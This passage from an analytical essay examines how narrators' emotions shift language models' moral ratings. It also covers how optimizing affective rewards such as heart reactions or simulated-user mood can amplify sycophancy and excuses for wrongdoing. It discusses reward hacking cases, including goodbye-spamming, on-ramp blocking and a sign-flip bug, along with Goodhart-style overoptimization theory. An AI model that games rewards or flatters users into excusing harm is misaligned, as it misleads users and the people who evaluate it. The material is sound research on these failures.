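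### When the narrator has feelings

An AI judge might also respond to the emotions of the person whose conduct it is judging. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used GPT-5.1 to write two versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion, without changing the act. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven language models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

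Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner, which is reasonable if it is their anniversary but not if the narrator has just cheated on him. The researchers measured the gap $G = \bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0$, where $\bar{s}_1$ is the average rating of the reasonable claims and $\bar{s}_0$ is the average rating of the unreasonable ones. If an emotion changes these averages from 5.5 and 3.0 to 4.0 and 4.5, the gap falls from 2.5 to −0.5, and the unreasonable claims are now rated higher.

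| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

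The table's shifts come from the Reddit situations, and its reversals come from the claims about deserving. Positive emotions usually raised acceptability and negative ones usually lowered it, and the effects were smaller in the stronger models. An average near zero can hide large changes in individual ratings. Negative emotions moved Qwen-3-30B's average rating by only 0.15, but the standard deviation of its shifts was 1.75, because some ratings rose a lot while others fell.

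Remorse accounts for part of this. Despite being unpleasant, it tended to raise acceptability ratings, while relief tended to lower them despite being pleasant. Pride and joy also lowered some models' ratings. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse and relief, Qwen-3-30B's average shift for negative emotions changed from +0.15 to −0.38.

The experiment may exaggerate how much emotion would affect ordinary judgments. The model received all three versions of a situation, with instructions to consider how much the emotions changed acceptability, which encourages it to find a difference. Reversals also include cases where the emotion corrected a wrong original order, and random variation between ratings could reverse the order of groups that were close. The largest effects came from small models, which few developers would now choose as moral judges.

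Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same systematic shifts. Four annotators rated 100 of the situations, and their ratings averaged 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 for versions with a positive emotion and 4.07 for versions with a negative one. Only one of the four rated positive versions higher and negative versions lower than the originals. But four people are too few to show how people generally respond, and their average shift for positive emotions was larger than GPT-5.1's.

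### When should a narrator's feelings count?

Calling these shifts a bias assumes that the narrator's emotion is irrelevant. Saim and Jiang draw on affect-as-information theory, which mostly concerns the feelings of the person making the judgment. Here the feeling belongs to the person being judged, so it may be a fact about the case. Some of the added phrases also supply a motive. "Out of compassion, I lied to my brother" and "Out of anger, I lied to my brother" describe the same lie told for different reasons, and many moral theories treat those reasons as relevant.

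Remorse is harder to interpret because it can support two conclusions. People usually feel remorse about things they think they did wrong, so it is some evidence that the act was wrong. It is also evidence that the person cares about the harm and may not repeat it, which is a reason to blame them less. If a judge rates an act as more acceptable because the narrator is sorry, it may be confusing forgiveness of the person with approval of the act. People may do this too, since all four human annotators rated acts as more acceptable when the narrator showed remorse.

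An AI judge could reasonably favor a gentle reply over a stern one for the user who hid a debt from their partner and feels awful. If it also favored a reply that called the concealment acceptable, the user's guilt would have helped to excuse the concealment. A user who boasted about fooling their partner might get a harsher verdict for the same act. That would be a reasonable judgment of the user's attitude, but the partner was deceived just as much in both cases.

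Joy unrelated to the act is a clearer case. If a user mentions being happy that their football team won, that is irrelevant to whether they should have hidden the debt, so any effect on the verdict is an error.

### Giving the judge an emotion

Researchers have also tried to induce emotions in the judging model itself, much as psychologists used bad smells on people. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparks of Rationality* by describing an emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. The prompts often had extreme effects. For example, a model prompted with mild fear never gambled, however good the odds. Changing the internal activity had smaller, less reliable effects that looked more like those in people. In judgments of legal blame, anger tended to increase blame and punishment when the model reasoned before answering,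 but this effect could weaken or reverse when the model answered directly.

The contrast with the disgust experiments is large, but a prompt that describes a feeling is close to an instruction to act it out, so the results are weak evidence that a model has anything like a mood. They do suggest that developers who want an AI judge's verdicts to stay the same should be careful about giving it an emotional persona, such as that of an outraged victim.

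*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied emotion that arose from the situation itself. In its game, one player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could pay up to 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 participants simulated by four language models. Before deciding whether to pay, each observer reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt about the division.

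Reported feelings were more closely correlated with punishment in three of the four models than in people. After controlling for cost, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishing an unfair division was −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini and −0.19 for people. The models also punished more often, and the cost of punishing affected their decisions less. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, while people's rate rose gradually as the unfairness grew.

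A second experiment left out the question about feelings. Both people and models punished less without it, and the drop was larger in three of the models than in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that the question draws attention to the unfairness, or that a model that has just written a very negative number then chooses an action to match it. Either way, asking an AI judge how a case makes it feel could make its verdict harsher, particularly for minor wrongs.

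### How to separate tone from verdict

None of these experiments varied a reply's tone independently of its moral verdict. A clean test would need at least four replies about the debt: warm and cold versions of both the candid reply and the excusing one. Suppose a reward model gives them the following invented scores.

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Excusing | 2.5 | 1.0 |

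This reward model ranks the candid reply first whenever the tone is the same, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that matched replies for tone. But a warm tone adds 1.5 points to a reply's score and a candid verdict adds only 0.5, so the warm excuse beats the cold candid reply by a full point.

The test would also need a second story in which the user did nothing wrong, perhaps because the partner knew about the debt and had asked not to discuss it. The correct reply would then be to reassure the user. Otherwise, a reward model that favored criticism of any kind would seem to evaluate morality well.

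To test how the narrator's emotions affect the judge, a researcher could add guilt about the debt, joy about a football match, or an irrelevant phrase of similar length to the same story. The judge should see each version in a separate conversation and answer separately whether the act was wrong, how much the person is to blame, and whether they are likely to do it again. Guilt could reasonably affect the last two answers, but joy about the match should affect none. Having the judge rate identical text several times would show how much its answers vary by chance.

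*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) applies part of this design to simulated jurors. It rates a defendant's statement for emotional appeal and remorse on separate five-point scales, and compares the severity of verdicts before and after the statement. A tearful speech that accepts no responsibility would score high on emotional appeal and low on remorse, so researchers can check whether emotional appeal alone makes verdicts less severe.

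Researchers testing how emotional tone affects moral judgments need to control the wording of the test as carefully as the emotions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four language models' verdicts on everyday conflicts were fairly stable after superficial edits but changed a lot when the story switched to another point of view. The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found an extreme case of this with reward models. On properly matched pairs from the commonsense section of ETHICS, one model chose the acceptable act 39% of the time with their standard prompt and 99.6% with a more explicit one. A researcher who used only the standard prompt could easily have blamed emotional tone for errors caused by the prompt.

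## When does optimizing an affective signal make conduct worse?

A reward model that scores a warm excuse too highly does harm only when someone uses the score to train or select replies. The effect then depends on which replies the policy already produces and how their scores compare. Shapira and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false, but their central theorem applies to any behavior that can be measured in a reply.

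### How a reward changes the mix of replies

As before, ideal training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, and rescales to give the trained policy $\pi_\beta$. Let $Z(x)$ be the average weight under the starting policy, and let $g(x,y)$ be a number describing the reply, such as 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. The average of $g$ after training is the starting policy's average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves

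$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since $Z$ is always positive, training makes a feature more common exactly when the starting policy's replies with that feature tend to have larger weights than its other replies.

For a yes-or-no feature that a share $p$ of the starting replies have, the change is

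$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of replies with the feature and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. If $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. Under weak pressure, then, it is enough to compare average rewards. If replies with the feature score higher on average, training makes them more common.

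Shapira and colleagues use $g$ to record whether a reply endorses a user's false belief. This measure of agreement does not account for morality. The general theorem also applies when $g$ records whether a reply excuses a wrong act, but they did not test this application.

The theorem holds regardless of why a reply scores well. Training will make excuses more common even if they score higher only because they contain more warm phrases.

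### Two kinds of confession

Suppose the starting policy excuses the hidden debt 30% of the time and criticizes it otherwise, and the reward is how the user feels after reading the reply. Excusing scores 1.0 and criticizing scores 0.4. At $\beta = 3$, training multiplies the odds of excusing over criticizing by $e^{3 \times 0.6}$, or about 6. The weights are then 1.81 for excusing and 0.7 for criticizing, so the trained policy excuses the debt 72% of the time.

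Other confessions may have the opposite result. A user might confess to damaging a borrowed bicycle and returning it without a word. A candid reply suggests telling the owner and paying for the repair, and most users feel better when they have an easy way to put things right. Here the scores are reversed, with 0.4 for the excuse and 1.0 for the criticism.

| | Excuses at the start | At $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 3$ |
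|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden debt (excuse scores higher) | 30% | 44% | 72% |
| Damaged bicycle (criticism scores higher) | 30% | 19% | 7% |
| All prompts, if 80% are like the bicycle | 30% | 24% | 20% |

Even when good feeling correlates with right advice overall, optimizing for it can make advice worse in some cases. Across all the starting replies, the reward in the last row has a correlation of 0.57 with giving the right verdict, and training on it reduces wrongful excuses by a third overall. But users who hid a debt get an excuse more than twice as often as they did before training.

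The cases that get worse are the confessions where honesty hurts, which may well include many of the more serious wrongs. A developer who checks only the average would miss this.

The starting policy matters too, because the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If the policy excuses the debt only 1% of the time at first, the same reward at $\beta = 3$ raises that to about 6%, compared with a rise from 30% to 72%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about facts, noting that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes. Even so, a sixfold increase in a rare kind of bad advice could affect many people if millions use the chatbot.

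### How comparisons create the gap

A modest bias among raters can produce a gap of 0.6 in a learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap corresponds to preferring the excuse in about 65% of comparisons. Training with this gap at $\beta = 3$ raises the rate at which the policy excuses the debt from 30% to 72%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to mixed pairs, which here means comparisons between one excusing reply and one candid reply. Comparing two excuses can show which is better written, but it does not show how excuses in general compare with candor. They define the mixed-pair bias as

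$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an excuse, $y_0$ is a candid reply, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the excuse. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, $B(x)$ equals the difference between the two groups' average rewards. When the choices do not fit the model, a positive bias still creates a gap in the same direction, provided it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

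Because the formula averages log-odds, it can favor candor even when excuses win most comparisons. Suppose that 80% of the excuses are tactful and beat a candid reply 70% of the time, while the other 20% are crude and win only 2% of the time. Excuses then win 56% of comparisons with candid replies. But the log-odds are 0.85 for the tactful excuses and −3.89 for the crude ones, so their weighted average is about −0.1. A developer comparing average rewards would conclude that the reward model slightly favors candor.

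That would be true only under very weak optimization pressure. The tactful excuses still score higher than the candid replies, and stronger training shifts probability toward them and away from the crude excuses. With the same starting share of 30%, excuses rise to about 44% at $\beta = 1$. A group's average reward can therefore wrongly predict whether its share will rise or fall once training is strong enough to favor the group's highest-scoring members.

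Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find the agreeing reply more supportive or tactful, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and prefer a reply that matches it. The researchers conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as happens with a heart reaction. In the hidden debt case, that person also has the most to gain from an excuse.

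### Does the gap predict what a policy does?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions with added pressure from the user. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They scored the replies with public reward models trained on human preferences, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

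Agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. The share was similar across the reward models, including the larger ones.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ adds optimization pressure without changing the language model. As $N$ grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

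The theory almost guarantees this direction if researchers measure the gap on the same replies they select from. This test is more informative because the replies used to measure the gap came from different language models, and the sign of the gap still carried over to the replies used for selection.

However, Shapira and colleagues obtained the agreeing and correcting replies by giving the model different instructions, which may also have changed its style. They did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred some replies partly for their encouraging manner. This distinction is central for an affective signal because a preference for encouragement calls for a different remedy from a preference for agreement. The 30% to 40% figure is also not an estimate of how often reward models favor excuses, because a false belief about muscle is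 quite different from a wrong done to a partner.

### When rare replies decide the result

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the covariance theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than $y$. The change in a feature is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big).$$

Only the order of the scores matters here. If every excuse scores higher than every candid reply, choosing the highest-scoring of four replies raises the share of excuses from 30% to 76%, whether the margin is 0.6 or 0.01.

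As the number of candidates $N$ grows, the selected reply is more likely to come from a small group with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half of the selected replies come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model could rank ordinary replies well and still make its worst mistakes in that 1%, and those mistakes would barely change its average accuracy.

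This is a particular problem when bad replies have more varied scores than good ones. Imagine that candid replies about the debt are all much alike, with an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Excuses average only 0.4, but they range from clumsy to brilliant, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If scores in each group follow a bell curve and 30% of replies are excuses, the selected reply is an excuse about this often:

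| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected reply is an excuse | 30% | 21% | 29% | 66% | 96% |

Selection improves the advice at first but makes it far worse when taken too far, even with the same reward and replies. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove the general pattern for right and wrong answers. The group with the higher average reward has the advantage when $N$ is small, but the group with the wider spread of rewards wins when $N$ is very large. The switch happens at a smaller $N$ when the difference in spread is large compared with the difference in averages.

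Whether an affective signal has this weakness is an empirical question. Tactful replies that say something unwelcome might also vary widely in how they make people feel, and the best of them could then score about as well as less candid replies.

Gui and colleagues looked for such reversals in real replies from public data on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with up to 32 replies per prompt. Reversals were rare, and all occurred in programming. This is reassuring about moderate selection on similar tasks, but the study did not include moral advice, and its results cannot show what happens when selecting from larger sets of replies. The chance of finding at least one reply from the top 0.1% is only 3% among 30 replies, but 63% among 1,000.

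Their theory also shows that the effect of selecting from more candidates depends on the kind of error in the reward. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting from more candidates keeps improving quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen reply, because a very high score is then more likely to reflect a large error than a good reply. If bad replies have larger errors than good ones, quality can fall below that of a randomly chosen reply even when the errors follow a bell curve.

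Penalizing a policy during training for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, may not prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

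Their proof works by making replies with extreme scores slightly more common. A policy can raise the average reward by about 5 by giving replies that score over 1,000 just 0.5% of the time. If the starting policy's chance of exceeding a score $t$ is $1/t^3$, a heavy tail, this change produces a KL divergence of about 0.07. Giving replies that score over a million 0.0005% of the time raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only about 0.00014. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.07 could raise the average by only about 0.4.

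Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible sequence, but they found no sign of the catastrophe that their theorem allows.

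Many affective signals are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails. Examples are a simulated user's mood scored from 0 to 100 and a valence of +1, 0 or −1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, though capping the scale can cause other errors if the real stakes are extreme. For example, a distress score capped at 10 cannot keep rising with the number of people a billing scheme cheats. A bounded reward can also still favor excuses, as the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.4 shows.

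### What does a correlation guarantee?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy.

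One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times as long as people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the original correlation contained almost no information about it.

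Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much a policy improves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the starting policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in the two average rewards, each divided by its standard deviation under the starting policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

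The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, also measures how far the policy has moved. It penalizes replies that were very unlikely at the start much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the proxy reward has risen by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen too. Otherwise, the formula does not guarantee improvement.

The mixture of debt and bicycle confessions can be used to check what this means for advice. Let the true reward be 1 for criticizing the wrong act and 0 for excusing it. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.57, and at $\beta = 3$ the proxy has risen by 0.56 standard deviations while $\chi^2$ is 0.38. The formula guarantees that excuses fall by at least 4 percentage points, and they actually fall by 10. Both figures are averages over all the prompts, so they are compatible with the 42-point rise in excuses for the hidden debt. On the debt prompts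 alone, the correlation is negative, so the reward is not a correlated proxy and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to supply the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37. Training on the proxy without any penalty for drift reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Limiting drift prevented a large loss here but improved only slightly on the starting policy.

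### The curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to see how true quality changes as a policy optimizes a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

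The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d).$$

The constants depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

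Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models have light-tailed errors. Such errors should not cause the decline if they are independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not. The features that a reward model wrongly favors may make replies worse.

Adding more data improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that developers should let the allowed policy drift grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

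All these gains are measured by the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup omits another source of error, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. With affective signals, this mismatch could be the main problem, since collecting more heart reactions would not correct a preference for excuses.

In such a case, a measured curve might never fall. When the policy in the debt example excuses 72% of the time instead of 30%, users' average feeling rises from 0.58 to 0.83. A developer who used that feeling as the gold score would see steady improvement, no matter how many partners still did not know about the debt.

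## What happened when models were trained on emotional reactions?

Developers have trained language models on emotional signals since at least 2019. The experiments described here recorded changes in flattery, refusals and follow-up questions, all of which matter for moral advice. They did not test whether the trained models gave worse moral verdicts, so any conclusion about moral conduct is an inference.

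### Happy stories and a sign error

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book excerpts cheerfully. Labelers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. Once the model had been trained on 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts. Training on 20,000 choices worked about equally well.

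The researchers also tried using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time, so the classifier was the worse proxy even for happiness. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, the text the classifier scored highest degenerated into strings like "easily easily easily!" Human choices were also an imprecise measure of happiness, since two labelers chose the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

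During one training run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what labelers would rate worst. This would normally produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the starting excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

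The accident shows that the "happiness" reward also reflected a rule about acceptable content. The researchers gave labelers this rule in their instructions, and labelers applied it even to happy passages. Chatbot users who tap a heart have no such instructions.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages that received hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This suggests that people who give hearts like the product, but not that they got good advice.

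The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples, and raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that it had enough to learn from. On new messages, the model scored one with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained directly on hearts, the model's average score on 10,000 prompts also predicted the change in hearts during live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

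Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The reward weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
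| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 of them, and a 28% increase means about 280 more.

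Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scale has no natural zero. The differences in score are more informative. A gap of 0.07 points implies that raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 points implies about 56%. So the average loss was fairly modest even at the higher weight.

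The most visible side effect was that the models kept saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, presumably because users often tapped one as they left. The version with the largest heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the reward model was still predicting hearts well. On average, it scored the trained models' responses 18% higher than the baseline's at the lower weight and 33% higher at the higher weight. Both figures fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the increases in hearts in the live test. The trained models did get more hearts, so the problem was that users can give a heart to a pleasant farewell as easily as to a useful answer.

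### What the hearts left out

The heart reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering these examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they kept them and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Heart reactions were negatively correlated with safety, and both versions trained on hearts had more safety violations than the baseline, about one more per 70 test prompts. The increase was no larger at the higher weight, so some of it may be chance.

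Han and colleagues also applied the safety reward only to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the heart reward to prompts from ordinary users. A confession about a hidden debt is much more like the ordinary prompts, so the safety reward might never be applied to the reply. Even if it were, a gentle excuse would probably not count as a safety violation.

The reward model also did poorly at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, although users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone. They did not test it on moral verdicts, but a model with this weakness seems unlikely to distinguish a sound verdict from a comforting excuse.

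Training on heart reactions made replies more cheerful but barely changed their length. It also roughly halved the number of follow-up questions, such as how else the chatbot could help. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends with a question about what is on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher heart score describes tough times as temporary and offers a list of resources.

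For the user with the hidden debt, that change could be as harmful as an explicit excuse. A chatbot may need to ask what the partner knows and whether the partner is making plans that depend on the money. If it offers a warm farewell instead, it avoids these questions without saying anything false. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, and users could easily confess such a debt in the last two.

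A missing heart is also ambiguous. Han and colleagues labeled every message without one as a negative example, but a user may value a reply without reacting to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a user's preference and the decision to give feedback as separate variables. Suppose 60% of users value the candid reply about the debt and 60% value the excusing one. If one in 200 of those who value the excusing reply taps a heart after being comforted, but only one in 1,000 of those who value the candid reply does so after hearing something painful, the excusing reply gets a heart 0.3% of the time and the candid reply 0.06%. The heart reward would then favor the excusing reply five to one, even though users valued the two equally.

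### Training on a simulated user's mood

Simulated users avoid the problem of missing reactions because they can react to every reply. Tencent's RLVER uses a simulated user's mood to train a chatbot in emotional support. Wang and colleagues gave each simulated user a personality, a backstory and an intention hidden from the chatbot. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how that person would feel and changes their mood score by up to 10 points. The reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

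The researchers used this reward to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on a benchmark of similar conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. Its score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because every change in the simulator's mood follows from explicit reasoning steps. A developer can inspect those steps, but they do not show whether a real person would feel the same way or whether the reply deserved that reaction.

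The benchmark cannot settle this either, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about a similar problem with human labelers. If the same people label the training data and judge the result, a high score shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgments capture what matters.

Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. When the researchers made the benchmark's users more reserved and demanding, the trained model scored 59.6. In everyday small talk, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. But all these scores came from simulated users. Earlier research had found that the mood scores correlated strongly with established psychological measures of empathy, but that correlation might not hold once a model is trained to raise the scores.

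The hidden intentions are the most important part of the design for moral advice. Wang and colleagues divided their 500 training scenarios as follows:

| What the simulated user wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Help reflecting on the incident and growing from it | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy instead of simple comfort | 64 |
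| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with the current difficulty | 58 |
| Sincere praise for their specific actions | 57 |

The instructions for writing the backstories specify that a simulated user's mood should rise when a reply fits the hidden intention and fall when it does not. In about a quarter of the scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are blameless or that they acted well, and the reward does not check whether this is true.

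Suppose two simulated users have hidden the same debt from their partners. One wants to hear that it wasn't their fault, and the other wants help reflecting on what they did. A reply that matches the user's hidden intention leaves their mood at 80, while the opposite reply leaves it at 30. A chatbot that is candid with both users earns rewards of 0.3 and 0.8, an average of 0.55. One that correctly guesses what each user wants to hear, and says it, earns 0.8 both times, even though both users did the same thing.

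A developer who tested this chatbot only on users who want to reflect would find it honest. The covariance theorem implies that training should still make excuses more common in conversations where they raise the reward. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often their model wrongly excused people, and the scenarios included no independent verdicts to compare its replies with.

The researchers tracked the model's strategies. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem remained rare. They take this as evidence of genuine empathy, and describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward prevented the model from exploiting. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the increase was understanding and how much was agreement. In the debt case, a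 candid reply would use problem analysis to explain why hiding the debt harmed the partner.

### An accurate reward model that failed in training

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize the kind of simulator that RLVER uses because it both plays the user and scores the conversation. They used separate models to play the user and judge the replies in their own tests. They also compared ways of turning judgments about empathy into a reward.

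Researchers trained two models on the same preference data. WorldPM, a reward model, gave each reply a single score. The other, a "generative" judge, was a language model that reasoned in writing before deciding whether a reply was better than a reference answer. On the main test set, WorldPM chose the better reply 98.0% of the time and the generative judge 93.3%, but the generative judge's test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders.

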